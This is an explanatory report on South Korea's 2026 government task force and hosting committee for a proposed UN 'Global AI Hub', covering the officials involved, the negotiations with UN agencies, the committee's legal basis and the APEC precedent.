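# South Korea's task force and hosting committee for a UN AI Hub, March 2026

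## Background: the people, the institutions and the origin of the plan

On 10 March 2026 South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, convened the first meeting of a government-wide task force to help create, and then host, a platform on which United Nations agencies would share AI infrastructure and run joint projects. The meeting committed the whole government to a plan that, according to officials, a few people in the ruling party and on the president's staff had devised. If the plan succeeds, UN bodies would have a shared base in South Korea for AI work they now do largely separately.

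The platform did not exist when the task force met, and it was still a plan in December 2026. MLex, a regulatory news service, summarized the official statement in *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026). According to that summary, the task force was meant to lead the creation of the platform and provide its headquarters. Officials called it a "UN AI Hub" in early March and a "Global AI Hub" from later that month.

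### President, prime minister and ministries

South Korean voters elect a president who is both head of state and head of government. The prime minister is the president's deputy, unlike the British prime minister or the German chancellor, who lead their governments. Under Article 86 of the constitution, in the English text hosted by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, the president appoints the prime minister with the consent of the National Assembly, the country's parliament. The prime minister assists the president and directs the ministries "under order of the President". Article 88, in the copy of the constitution held by CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights law, makes the president chair and the prime minister vice-chair of the State Council, or cabinet, which has 15 to 30 other members.

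The Jerusalem Post calls the prime minister's job largely ceremonial and administrative. The administrative part matters more for the hub, which needs many ministries to work together. The prime minister has an Office for Government Policy Coordination, led by an official of ministerial rank, which directs and supervises the central ministries and coordinates their policies. An ordinary minister has no such authority over other ministers. The science ministry knows about computing power, but it does not write the national budget or negotiate with international organisations. In July 2026, the science, finance and foreign ministries jointly briefed foreign diplomats in Seoul, representing more than 60 countries, on the hub, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석*.

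Prime Minister Kim had run a similar operation before, as chair of the committee that organised South Korea's 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kim Min-seok Chairs 8th Meeting* (2025) records that he made four on-site inspections before first chairing the committee that September. On 24 November 2025 he also opened a new series of meetings for ministers concerned with science and technology. MLex's *South Korean ministers hold inaugural AI meeting* (2025) reports that about 20 ministers and senior officials attended and that most of the ten agenda items were on AI, though the science minister was due to chair later meetings.

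It is still a little odd that the hub was assigned to the prime minister, because the president's office already coordinated AI policy. 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, describes the division of labour as the government rebuilt it in August 2026, after several key people had left because of elections. The presidential office coordinates the ministries, the National AI Strategy Committee (the top AI policy body, which the president chairs) handles medium- and long-term strategy, and the science ministry carries policy out. Under this arrangement, a cross-ministry AI project belongs with the president's staff.

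The most likely explanation is that the hub is only partly an AI project, and much of it is diplomacy, budgeting and law. Somebody also had to meet the heads of UN agencies as a counterpart, which a prime minister can do and a presidential secretary cannot. A weakness of the arrangement is that prime ministers stay in office only as long as the president wants them to. Kim left office on 30 June 2026, less than four months after the task force first met.

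### Why "the UN" is many organisations

The Secretariat, the Secretary-General's staff, is at the centre of the United Nations. The organisations around it do much of the practical work in areas such as health, labour, food and children's welfare, and their legal status varies.

A specialised agency is an independent international organisation linked to the UN by an agreement. States found it by treaty, join it separately from the UN, pay it dues and choose its head through its governing body. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO) are examples. The ILO dates from 1919 and is older than the UN.

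The UN General Assembly created the funds and programmes, such as UNICEF, the children's fund, and the UN Development Programme. The Secretary-General normally has a large say in who leads them, but each has its own head, an executive board of states and its own budget, funded mainly by voluntary contributions. Some bodies fit neither description. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), for example, joined the UN system in 2016 as a "related organisation" and kept its own constitution and member states.

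The central difficulty for a country that wants to host a shared AI platform is that the Secretary-General can encourage the WHO to take part but cannot order it to send staff to South Korea. Each organisation decides for itself, overseen by a governing body whose member states may want the money and jobs to go elsewhere. Kim therefore approached the organisations individually. Diplomacy Beyond reports that in March 2026 he met Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Amy Pope of the IOM and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of the WHO separately, before six agencies signed a non-binding letter of intent.

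The name "UN AI Hub" overstated the plan from the start, because no single signature could commit the whole UN. South Korea could collect promises from separate organisations, but each promise depended on how much that organisation's head and board were willing to commit. *South Korea signs letter of intent with 6 UN agencies* (Gokce, 2026) reports that the government itself describes the hub more loosely, as a platform that brings UN bodies together with South Korea's public and private sectors to work on global problems.

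### The people behind the bid

Kim Min-seok, born in 1964 and a close ally of President Lee Jae Myung, became Lee's first prime minister on 3 July 2025. Parliament approved him by 173 votes to 3, with 3 invalid ballots, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jae Myung Approves Prime Minister Appointment*. The main opposition party boycotted the vote. Kim has degrees from Harvard, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Rutgers, and he first entered parliament in 1996.

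Kim left because of party politics, apparently not because of the hub. When Lee nominated Han Seong-sook, the minister for small businesses and a former head of the internet company Naver, to succeed him, Jung (2026), in *South Korea President Lee taps SME Minister Han Seong-sook for prime minister*, noted that Kim was expected to seek the leadership of the ruling Democratic Party. He has led the party since 17 August 2026. The hub bid lost him as its chairman but still has a supporter leading the president's party, which is some help because the project will need parliament to approve funding.

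According to officials who spoke to the press, three less prominent people did much of the work. Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), a long account from late May, describes their roles.

Cha Ji-ho is a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly. He was previously a professor at the University of Manchester and worked with Doctors Without Borders, and according to the newspaper he reached senior UN officials through acquaintances from those years. In April 2026 President Lee gave him a plaque of appreciation for his work on AI and social policy. Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, is a different person.

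Kim Woo-chang is the AI policy secretary in the Blue House, South Korea's presidential office. He came to the post from KAIST, a leading science and technology university, and had worked with Cha before either of them had any influence on government policy. On 24 March 2026 he reported on progress and next steps to the hosting committee, the higher body under the prime minister.

Oh Hyun-joo is third deputy director of the National Security Office, in effect one of the president's deputy national security advisers. Asia Business Daily describes Oh as an expert in negotiations with international organisations. The job also covers economic security, and in January 2026 Oh chaired the first working-level meeting between government and business on the subject.

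None of the three runs a ministry, and Cha, a member of parliament, holds no executive post. Yet the newspaper names Cha and Kim Woo-chang as the coordinators of the prime minister's task force. Members of parliament rarely negotiate alongside the government, even in South Korea, where party and presidential office work closely together. This arrangement helps explain why the foreign ministry appears in this story mainly as the body that arranged the meetings.

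### From a party committee to a government task force

Asia Business Daily's account of the plan's origin needs to be read with some care. It was published days after South Korea issued a joint statement on the hub with nine international organisations and five development banks, when everyone involved was in a good mood. Its sources are the presidential office, the government and the Democratic Party, which all had credit to claim, and it gives the most credit to the president. The dates of public events can be checked against other records, but the details of who first had which idea and who stayed up all night come from the participants' own memories.

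By their account, the plan dates back to 2024, when Lee led the Democratic Party and told Cha to develop an AI strategy. That November the party set up a Future Governance Committee. Cha and Kim Woo-chang took part, and together they drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies. Cha reportedly worked on the AI strategy at night after spending his days at rallies for the impeachment of President Yoon Suk Yeol.

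The Democratic Party was in opposition at that time, although the English version of the article calls it the ruling party. The newspaper notes that it used AI translation, so the error may not be in the Korean version. Yoon, of the rival People Power Party, was still president and had launched his own AI committee only weeks earlier. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) records the launch under the date of 26 September.

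Cha and Kim Woo-chang wrote their paper in late 2024 for a government that did not yet exist. An opposition party cannot offer the UN a building or a budget, or sign anything for the state. The article quotes nothing from the paper, so the claim that the 2026 hub puts the 2024 alliance into practice rests on what the paper's drafters and their colleagues say. The claim is plausible because the same two men were involved in both, but that does not show how much of the later design was already in the paper.

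Lee won the presidency in June 2025. On 29 September, Koo Yun-cheol told a symposium in Seoul that the country had a good chance of attracting a UN AI headquarters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoonchul* (2025). CIA's *Korea, South* (2026) lists Koo as both deputy prime minister for the economy and finance minister.

Koo argued that the United States is strong in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but lacks a manufacturing base, while Korea has world-class manufacturing. He said both countries would gain from putting American software into Korean hardware. Korea's advantage would then lie in what he called "moving AI", meaning robots, autonomous vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. He argued that states would need to register or otherwise manage such machines because they could kill or destroy if misused. Koo said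 that discussions on this had begun at the UN and that Korea could play a central part. He also promised more than 10 trillion won for AI industries in the following year's budget.

Koo's idea was different from the hub, though the two could sound alike. He wanted a home for international rules on robots, and based his case on Korean industry. The hub is a place for UN agencies to share computing and run projects on problems such as health and climate. The May 2026 account of the hub's origin does not mention Koo. His speech is good evidence that people at the top of government considered hosting a UN body for AI a respectable ambition by September 2025, but weak evidence that anyone was then following Cha's plan.

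In the same month, Taewon Kim (2025), who directs AI policy research at the National Information Society Agency, a public body, showed slides on the national AI strategy that included a special zone labelled "AI Hub of Asia-Pacific". The goal of a regional AI hub was therefore already in the government's presentations when APEC's leaders met in the city of Gyeongju that autumn.

The summit gave the wish international support. According to Asia Business Daily, the leaders' joint declaration provided for an "Asia-Pacific AI Center" in Korea, the first international AI body the country would host. An APEC official told the newspaper that some members had objected and that Oh's all-night efforts had saved the deal. A regional agreement does not by itself create an institution with staff and money, but South Korea had now persuaded a group of governments, at least on paper, to place a shared AI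 body in the country. The people around the president drew a lesson from that.

According to Asia Business Daily, Kim Woo-chang reasoned that if APEC's AI centre could come to Korea, other organisations' AI work could too. He proposed gathering the AI functions of all international organisations in the country. The newspaper doesn't date the proposal, but he must have made it between the APEC summit and the task force's first meeting on 10 March 2026, just over four months later.

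Officials also told the newspaper why they thought the agencies might listen. They said the UN was neglecting AI because its organisations competed with one another and the United States had suspended funding, and that the individual agencies could not plan for themselves because they had no AI experts. The explanation for the neglect is believable, since bodies that depend on contributions struggle to start new programmes when a large contributor stops paying, and an outside offer of infrastructure then becomes more attractive. The claim that the agencies had no experts is too strong. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, has run a yearly conference called AI for Good since 2017, which required people who understood the subject. It is fairer to say that expertise was thin and scattered, which is also the best argument for a shared platform.

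In February 2026 the government finished its main planning document for AI, the National AI Strategy Committee's AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028 (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026). The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, most of them with a responsible ministry and a deadline. If the hub had come out of the usual AI policy process, one would look for it in the plan's chapter on international cooperation.

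That chapter has three tasks, numbered 97 to 99, and none of them proposes a hub for UN agencies. Task 97 has the foreign ministry put forward Korean initiatives at the UN, APEC, the G20 and similar forums. Task 99 deals with AI safety. Task 98 is the closest to the hub. It gives the science ministry until the second quarter of 2026 to prepare plans for the Asia-Pacific AI centre and for an "Asia-Pacific AI hub" zone. The zone is for talent, start-ups and large technology companies, not seconded UN staff, and offers help with visas, office space, computing, data and regulation. Its backers wanted an open-source community for the APEC region.

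The plan leaves out the hub, although it refers to a cabinet meeting of 10 February 2026 and so was still being edited four weeks or less before Kim Min-seok convened the task force. The committee had a first draft in November 2025, so a proposal from early 2026 may have come too late to add to the tasks that ministries had already negotiated. Or the presidential office may have kept the idea out of a public document while it sounded out the agencies. Either way, the February chapter is consistent with the officials' story on one point, that the hub came from a small circle near the president, outside the country's formal AI plan.

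The science ministry was in charge of the Asia-Pacific centre, and the National AI Strategy Committee was to supervise progress through regular meetings. By March, responsibility for the hub had gone to the prime minister instead. According to Asia Business Daily, the prime minister, Cha or the foreign ministry would then talk to international organisations late at night because of the time difference, and at dawn Kim Woo-chang would go over the strategy with the Blue House.

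## The meeting of 10 March 2026

The task force first met on Tuesday, 10 March 2026. By 17:21 Seoul time, MLex had posted a short English summary of the Korean statement from the prime minister's office.

There is little English-language coverage of the meeting. MLex gives the task force's purpose but no venue, agenda or list of attendees, and doesn't quote Kim. Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* lists Cha Ji-ho, Kim Woo-chang and officials "from relevant ministries" as accompanying Kim to the Geneva signing a week later, where the science ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, signed for South Korea. These people were clearly working on the hub that month, and most of them probably attended the 10 March meeting, but the article doesn't confirm this. Asia Business Daily has a photograph of the hosting committee meeting at the government complex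 in central Seoul on 24 March, but the task force may have met elsewhere two weeks earlier.

### Founding a platform and hosting it

The task force had two jobs, to help found the platform and to bring its headquarters to South Korea.

Countries that bid for international bodies usually only have to compete to host them. When South Korea won the headquarters of the Green Climate Fund in 2012, governments had already agreed to create the fund, and its board chose between six candidate countries. On 10 March 2026, the AI Hub did not yet exist, and it had no board or list of candidate hosts. The task force therefore also had to "support South Korea's engagement in discussions" about setting up the platform within the UN, according to MLex. By this description, South Korea was one participant in discussions that others could end.

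To get the platform founded, South Korea had to persuade the agencies that sharing AI resources would be useful to them wherever the equipment and staff were. To get the headquarters, it also had to persuade them that South Korea was the right place. An agency could easily accept the first argument and reject the second, so South Korea could have ended up designing a platform for Switzerland to host. Geneva was the obvious alternative. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea’s UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), an analysis from a regional news outlet, points out that Geneva is still the working centre of the AI for Good network, which links dozens of UN agencies and partner institutions.

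Putting both jobs in one task force was a sensible answer to this risk. A government that writes the plan, offers the infrastructure and makes the case to the agencies has a large advantage when they discuss location. But combining them also makes the plan look less impartial, because the country telling the agencies they need a new platform also wants to host it.

The phrase "within the UN" was also ambiguous. It could mean a body created by the General Assembly or another UN organ, or an arrangement that several agencies join by separate agreements. The summary of the statement doesn't specify which. Nearly three weeks later, Breeze in Busan wrote that the result might still be a training platform, a centre for cooperation on particular themes, a regional office for carrying out projects, or several sites with different functions. Some of these would be more modest than the word "headquarters"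 suggests.

### What made the bid official

The March coverage suggests that the initiative for the hub came from Seoul. Indian Abroad's *South Korea* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS that draws on South Korea's Yonhap agency, calls the hub "a newly proposed initiative by the South Korean government" and says its name was tentative. Neither the March reports on the hub nor Asia Business Daily's long account from May mentions a UN call for bids.

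The meeting made the bid a declared policy of the South Korean government. Until then it had been the project of a small group. Now the prime minister was publicly responsible for it, and a working body was to prepare it. The meeting did not register South Korea as a candidate with anyone or oblige a UN agency to reply.

This official status still matters. Breeze in Busan argues that the main change in March was in the proposal's standing inside the South Korean state. Many ideas in government remain material for speeches for years, and few reach the point where ministries must decide who leads, which law applies and who pays. This assessment seems right, although it covers the whole month, including the Geneva signing, not just the task force meeting. An announcement by the prime minister also makes it embarrassing for the government to drop the idea quietly.

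In May, officials told Asia Business Daily that seven countries had competed to host the hub: South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. A senior government official said the others had offered far larger contributions than South Korea. The newspaper also reported that staff of international organisations from the United States and Europe preferred to work in Western countries.

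This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. The same article credits the South Korean delegation with presenting a plan for AI that the UN had overlooked. Six other governments could have bid for a platform that South Korea had only just proposed, but they would have had to move very quickly, and the article cites no offer, deadline or selection procedure. Switzerland's behaviour is also odd for a rival. Diplomacy Beyond reports that on 18 March the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, asked for a telephone call with Kim, who spent part of the 20 minutes explaining what the hub was and asking Switzerland to take an interest in it. Parmelin said he wanted to continue discussing it.

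Other countries may have been offering individual UN agencies money for AI offices, and South Korean officials may have counted these offers as rival bids. That would explain why the officials remembered a contest. This is only a guess, and the claim about seven bidders is weak without a document from the UN to support it.

### The committee, the directive and the advisers

The best-documented decision of that week was Kim's appointment as head of the hosting committee. Indian Abroad, citing Yonhap, reported on 12 March that he had been named "this week". Diplomacy Beyond also reports Kim saying he would chair a new committee on the matter, but it does not date the remark.

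Breeze in Busan gives a different order, with the task force first, then the Geneva letter and then the higher-level committee. Both accounts can be right if the government decided on the committee and its chairman around 10 March and the committee began work after Kim came home. The committee's meeting on 24 March fits this. In that case, Kim travelled to New York and Geneva as the head of a committee that may not yet have met.

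The 10 March meeting is also said to have decided that the committee would be based on a prime-ministerial directive, which binds government offices but is not a statute, and that private advisers would help it. These two claims have weaker support. Neither MLex's summary nor the Indian Abroad story mentions a directive or advisers, or names anyone outside government who might have advised the committee.

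### The aims and the "top three"

The stated purpose was to help solve global problems by "sharing AI-related infrastructure and advancing joint projects with various UN agencies", in MLex's English wording. The prime minister's office presented these as hopes. "Infrastructure" here would ordinarily mean computing power, data and the systems for using them, but the summary contains no definition of the term and no example of a joint project.

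Two days later, the description of the hub had already widened. MLex's summary lists South Korea and the UN agencies as participants, while Indian Abroad's report also includes South Korea's private sector. Adding companies matters because an agency that develops products with the host country's firms has more conflicts of interest to worry about than one that shares a computing centre with other agencies. The Korean statement may have mentioned companies in a passage that MLex's summary left out, so the change could be in the reporting rather than the policy.

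Diplomacy Beyond reports that Kim also described the hub as part of South Korea's push to become a "global top 3 AI powerhouse". The article gives no date for this remark either, so it isn't certain that he made it at the meeting.

South Korea's goal of joining the world's top three in AI was older than the hub bid. The action plan of the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) traces the goal to the committee's launch on 8 September 2025. The committee then set out three lines of policy for reaching it: creating an environment in which AI companies and research can grow, using AI throughout the country, and contributing to a "global AI basic society", roughly a world where everybody shares in the benefits. The last of its 12 strategic areas was global AI initiatives. The committee approved the plan on 25 February 2026, 13 days before the task force met. According to Financial News'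 *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026), the approval allowed government agencies to begin building the goal into policy.

The plan's tasks did not include the hub, but Kim could link it to the plan's goal of making South Korea an AI power. This was useful domestically because even a ministry that saw little reason to spend time on UN agencies already had instructions to help achieve that goal.

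It is less obvious how a UN platform would move South Korea up a ranking. Hosting international staff does not produce better models or more chips, so the benefit would have to come indirectly, through contacts, influence over standards, and business for South Korean companies. In May, Cha told Asia Business Daily that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for the country's AI firms.

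The same argument could do harm abroad. Breeze in Busan warns that the UN system is unlikely to trust a host that seems eager to use a shared project for national prestige, and that the hub needs some distance from efforts to promote domestic industry. South Korea's negotiators seem to have understood this. An official from Cha's office told Asia Business Daily that they had presented AI to the agencies as a basic social good, and that this suited the UN's philosophy better than presenting it as a technology for profit.

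Giving foreign partners one reason and domestic ministries another is not dishonest if both are true. Six agencies signed a letter of intent on 17 March despite the talk of a top-three place, but the letter was non-binding, so they risked little by signing. The tension between the two reasons is likely to matter more once the agencies and South Korea have to agree on who chooses the hub's projects and which companies may take part.

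### Agencies, city, cost and date

MLex's summary of the 10 March statement names no agency, city, budget or opening date. Later events show that most of these details were still undecided.

Indian Abroad reported on 12 March that Kim planned to visit likely partners in New York (the UN, UNICEF and the UN Development Programme) and Geneva (the WHO, the ILO and the IOM). UNICEF was not among the agencies that signed on 17 March. The International Telecommunication Union and the World Food Programme did sign, although neither had been on the published itinerary.

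On 30 June, 박 (2026) reported in *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* that the government was only then starting to choose a city, under the science ministry and the National Information Society Agency. Goyang, a city near Seoul, was still entering the competition in August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub*. The government was therefore asking UN agencies to support a headquarters in South Korea months before it could tell them which city their staff would live in.

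박 reports that a supplementary budget passed in April provided 500 million won (a few hundred thousand US dollars) to select the site, not to build or run the hub. According to Asia Business Daily, officials were still discussing in late May whether to include the hub's expenses in the following year's budget proposal. They were also negotiating with the UN over how many people it would send and what share of the staff would be Korean. They hoped to open the hub in 2027.

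It was reasonable to leave these questions open in March. Nobody can budget for a platform before knowing which agencies will join and what they want from it. Naming a city early would also have disappointed every other region that wanted the hub, before there was anything to give the winner. Still, the bid at that stage was only an offer to host, and South Korea had not yet worked out the terms.

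### Why the meeting came a week before Geneva

None of the reports gives a reason for the date. Kim convened the task force on Tuesday 10 March, was due to leave for the United States on Thursday and attended the signing in Geneva the following Tuesday.

His trip to the United States and Switzerland seems to have become public at short notice. On Monday 9 March his office announced that he would speak at the Boao Forum, a conference in China, from 24 to 27 March. The Korea Times (2026) called this his second trip abroad since taking office, after a visit to Washington in January. That count was out of date within three days, so either the US and Swiss trip was planned very late or his office was not yet ready to announce it.

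The hub was only one reason for Kim's trip. His staff were arranging a meeting in Washington with the US vice president, JD Vance, where Kim could discuss tariffs and a bill supporting South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. Parliament was due to pass the bill on the day he left. Indian Abroad reports both purposes but does not connect the bill's timetable to the task force's.

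The agencies had probably heard about the hub well before 10 March. Six international organisations rarely agree on a joint text within seven days, even a non-binding one, and officials later told Asia Business Daily that the negotiation had taken a few months. If so, talks with the agencies were already well advanced when the task force first met.

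## The hosting committee and its legal basis

The hosting committee gave the prime minister a way to make ministries find staff, a site and money for the hub. The government's published AI plan did not require any ministry to find these.

### What is known about the directive

The committee is reportedly based on a prime-ministerial directive, but the text of that directive has not been found. Press reports and summaries of official statements on the hub do not give its title, number or date, or describe the committee's membership, term, secretariat or rules on private advisers. The government normally publishes directives of this rank, so the text may be public even though reporters have not quoted it.

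The decree behind the National AI Strategy Committee gives some idea of what such a text would contain. *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화*, by the law firm Shin & Kim (2025), compares that decree with the rules for the committee's predecessor. The new decree raised membership from 45 to 50 and the number of vice-chairs from one to three, and made the private-sector vice-chair full-time. It added the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small businesses. It also made the committee responsible for coordinating ministries and checking whether they had carried out AI policy.

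A directive on the hub would need to cover similar matters on a smaller scale, such as which ministers must attend and what they may decide. The science, foreign and finance ministers are very likely members, since their ministries did much of the later work, but this is an inference.

The private advisers remain unnamed, which matters because the people best qualified to advise on an AI platform often work for companies that would like to supply it. The strategy committee now has rules for such conflicts of interest in Article 9 of the AI Basic Act, which covers excluding members, challenging them and having them step aside (English version listed under South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The hosting committee may have similar rules, and UN agencies would have good reason to ask to see them.

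### Directive, decree and statute

South Korean law has several ranks of rules. The *2026 법제업무편람* (2026), a Ministry of Government Legislation handbook for officials who draft laws, opens with the procedures for statutes, presidential decrees, and ordinances of the prime minister and ministries, a list that does not include directives. An ordinance of the prime minister is law and can affect the public, while a directive is an internal order from a superior to subordinates. English translations do not always distinguish between the two.

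| | Statute | Presidential decree | Prime-ministerial directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The National Assembly | The president, after the cabinet discusses it | The prime minister |
| Binding force | Binds the public, the government and the courts | Binds them too, within the limits of the constitution and statutes | Binds offices and officials under the prime minister |
| Money | Can create a fund or a duty to spend, but spending still needs a budget | Provides none | Provides none |
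| Duration | Until the Assembly repeals it or it expires | Until a president repeals it or it expires | Until a prime minister withdraws it or it expires |
| Role of the National Assembly | Debates it and votes on it | Does not vote, but can pass a statute that overrides it | Does not vote, but can question ministers and refuse money |

The directive is binding because the prime minister has authority over the central ministries. A prime minister can use such a directive to order the science ministry to prepare a site, the foreign ministry to open talks, and both to report by a set date. Officials who ignore a lawful order risk disciplinary action.

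The main advantage of forming a committee without a statute or decree is speed. A statute needs a majority in parliament. Drafts of statutes and decrees normally go through a public notice period of at least 40 days, although the government can shorten it, and a decree must also go to the cabinet. President Lee took office on 4 June 2025, and the decree on the strategy committee took effect on 4 September, according to MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025). The president had promised that committee in his campaign, and the decree still took three months. By contrast, the hosting committee was meeting two weeks after the task force's first session.

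The prime minister cannot use a directive to spend money that parliament has not approved. Ministries can assign existing staff and use existing budgets, which is enough for travel, studies and negotiations but not for a campus. Under the constitution, parliament decides the budget but cannot add a new item without the government's consent. The government must therefore request the money for the hub, and parliament must approve it. Ministries could use the committee to settle the request before they start competing for the same funds.

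A directive also does not bind UN agencies, private companies or courts. Exempting foreign staff from tax or giving an international body immunity from lawsuits requires a treaty or a statute.

The prime minister's power to direct ministries does not cover Kim Woo-chang and Oh Hyun-joo, who work for the president, or Cha Ji-ho, who sits in parliament. The directive therefore could not require the three to keep negotiating, though it could require ministries to follow up on what they had negotiated.

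The strategy committee became a statutory body in January 2026, when the AI Basic Act took effect, according to the news site Digital Today. A later government would need a parliamentary vote to abolish it, but could replace a committee founded by decree without one. The hosting committee has no such protection. That seems acceptable for a body whose job is to win a bid, but much less so if it is also supposed to supervise the hub for years afterwards.

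### The APEC precedent

South Korea had recently tested the idea that a project goes better with the prime minister in charge. In 2024, when the country was preparing to host the 2025 APEC summit, the organising committee was under the foreign ministry and the foreign minister chaired it.

On 30 August 2024, two months after the government chose Gyeongju as the host city, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo held a meeting on the preparations. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) announced that the government had decided to move the committee under the prime minister, who would replace the foreign minister as chair. Ministers would replace vice ministers as the government's members. The government also planned to enlarge the preparatory office, which did the daily work.

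The change in membership was probably the most useful part. A summit needs hotels, roads, police, airport procedures and cultural events, and the foreign minister has no authority over most of the ministries responsible for them. Five of the attendees at the August meeting were vice ministers, who can report problems but often have to consult their ministers before promising staff or money. With ministers attending and their superior chairing, the committee could make more decisions during its meetings.

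The prime minister took over the authority to settle disputes, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which knew the subject, kept the lead in practical matters. Han asked the ministries and local governments to speed up their work "led by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs".

The committee's eighth meeting, on 5 September 2025, shows how this worked under Kim Min-seok. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it covered construction, the gala dinner, arrivals and departures, security and business events. Kim told the foreign ministry and others to set up an on-site task force to look for problems from the visitors' point of view. He also urged Chey Tae-won, chairman of the Korean Chamber of Commerce and Industry, to take the lead on business events. The APEC committee therefore had a named private-sector figure with a known job, and nobody has yet been able to identify one for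 the hub.

It is hard to say how much the chair's rank improved the result, because the evidence comes from the government's own press releases, which are unlikely to mention disputes between ministers or missed deadlines. Builders were still not due to finish the core facilities until mid-September 2025, weeks before the leaders arrived, and the foreign minister might have met that schedule too. The record does show that the government thought vice ministers under a foreign minister were not enough, and changed the arrangement with more than a year to go.

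The committee also survived two impeachments and a change of the party in power. Parliament impeached President Yoon and then Han Duck-soo in December 2024. Han returned to office in March 2025 and resigned in May, and a different party won the presidency in June. Kim, the new prime minister, then took over the committee.

This is only partly encouraging for the hub. Every government in that period knew that foreign leaders would arrive in Gyeongju in the autumn of 2025, and no prime minister wanted to receive them at an unfinished venue. South Korea had already secured the summit and chosen the city by the time the prime minister took over that committee. The hub's committee began with no agreed institution, no city and no binding deadline, so a new prime minister could let the hoped-for 2027 opening slip with little embarrassment.

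### The meeting of 24 March

The hosting committee met on 24 March 2026, a week after the Geneva signing, and heard Kim Woo-chang's report on progress and plans. The photo caption in Asia Business Daily that records the meeting does not list those present or mention any decision.

Kim Min-seok was due to speak at the Boao Forum in China, which opened the same day, so he may not have chaired the meeting. He could also have chaired it before leaving or changed his travel plans.

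A member of the president's staff reported to the committee, although it is under the prime minister and one might expect the science minister or an official from the prime minister's office to do so. This is a sign of how much of the strategy came from the president's office.

### Who did what

Kim Min-seok convened the task force, met the heads of agencies, and on 21 May welcomed the international organisations and development banks to Seoul for the ceremony where they issued the joint statement. His rank as prime minister matters for this work, because the head of a UN agency will more readily fly to Seoul to meet a prime minister than to meet a director-general in a ministry.

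Oh Hyun-joo and Kim Woo-chang advised from the president's office, and the foreign ministry arranged the meetings.

Cha's role is the hardest to define. The English version of the Asia Business Daily article can be read as crediting either Cha or an official in his office with leading the negotiations. Either way, the state's lead negotiator worked in parliament, outside the chain of command that a directive creates. This may have made the talks faster and less formal, but it also makes it harder to know which promises the government stands behind. The letter of intent avoided that problem because a vice minister of science signed it.

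The science ministry's role grew as the work moved from persuasion to choosing a site. 박 reported that, by 30 June, the government was also creating a new unit for the hub. The unit's name, size and place in the government are still unclear. It would make sense to put it in or near the science ministry, which was already handling the site work, but it could also go in the prime minister's office.

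At the May ceremony, finance minister Koo Yun-cheol presented a plan to link the hub with his ministry's own project, a second hub run by multilateral development banks, which lend to poorer countries. According to Digital Today's *South Korea declares global AI hub vision with nine international organisations*, he said UN bodies would find out what countries need and develop and test AI tools, and the banks would help pay for wider use. The World Bank already had a centre for AI and digital knowledge in Songdo, a district of Incheon, which opened in December 2025.

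Koo's plan illustrates why somebody above the ministries has to be in charge. The finance ministry deals with the banks, the science ministry with the technology and the foreign ministry with the UN, so each could build something reasonable that doesn't fit with the others' work. The government, the organisations and the banks agreed in May to draw up an implementation plan through working groups, which were therefore due to handle much of the detailed coordination. The hosting committee would still be the natural place to settle a dispute between South Korean ministries about what to offer.

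### After Kim Min-seok

Han Seong-sook became prime minister on 1 July 2026. If the directive makes whoever is prime minister the chair of the hosting committee, as is usual, she became chair that day without a new order. If it named Kim personally, the government would have had to amend it for her to take over. No report found so far confirms that she has chaired a meeting.

Han's first official engagement was a meeting with the ministers responsible for AI, at which she called for faster adoption, according to *韓총리 "AI 전환 속도감 있게…지역균형발전과 대·중소기업 동반성장 기대"* (양, 2026). Nine days later, she attended an early-morning lecture on AI that her office held for its senior officials and staff. The office had named her the "AI innovation prime minister" and wanted to become competent in AI, according to *'AI 혁신 총리' 납시오…세종 아닌 서울에서 "AI, AI, AI!* (정, 2026).

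These are mostly domestic aims. Kim had used his first months as chair to travel and meet the heads of UN agencies. Han's early events promoted the use of AI in South Korean government and business. She could easily support both the hub and domestic AI use, but a prime minister has limited time, and the hub was her predecessor's project.

The ministries continued without Kim. The project no longer depended on his availability by the time they gave their joint briefing to foreign diplomats, two weeks after he left.

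The 24 March session is the hosting committee's only meeting with a confirmed date. There may have been others, since government committees often meet without press coverage. A low number of meetings would not prove neglect, because senior committees in South Korea tend to approve work that others have prepared. Digital Today reports that the National AI Strategy Committee held about 300 subcommittee meetings but only two plenary ones in the months after its launch in September 2025. The activity of the task force and the new unit is therefore a better measure of whether the hub is progressing, although there is little public information about their meetings either.

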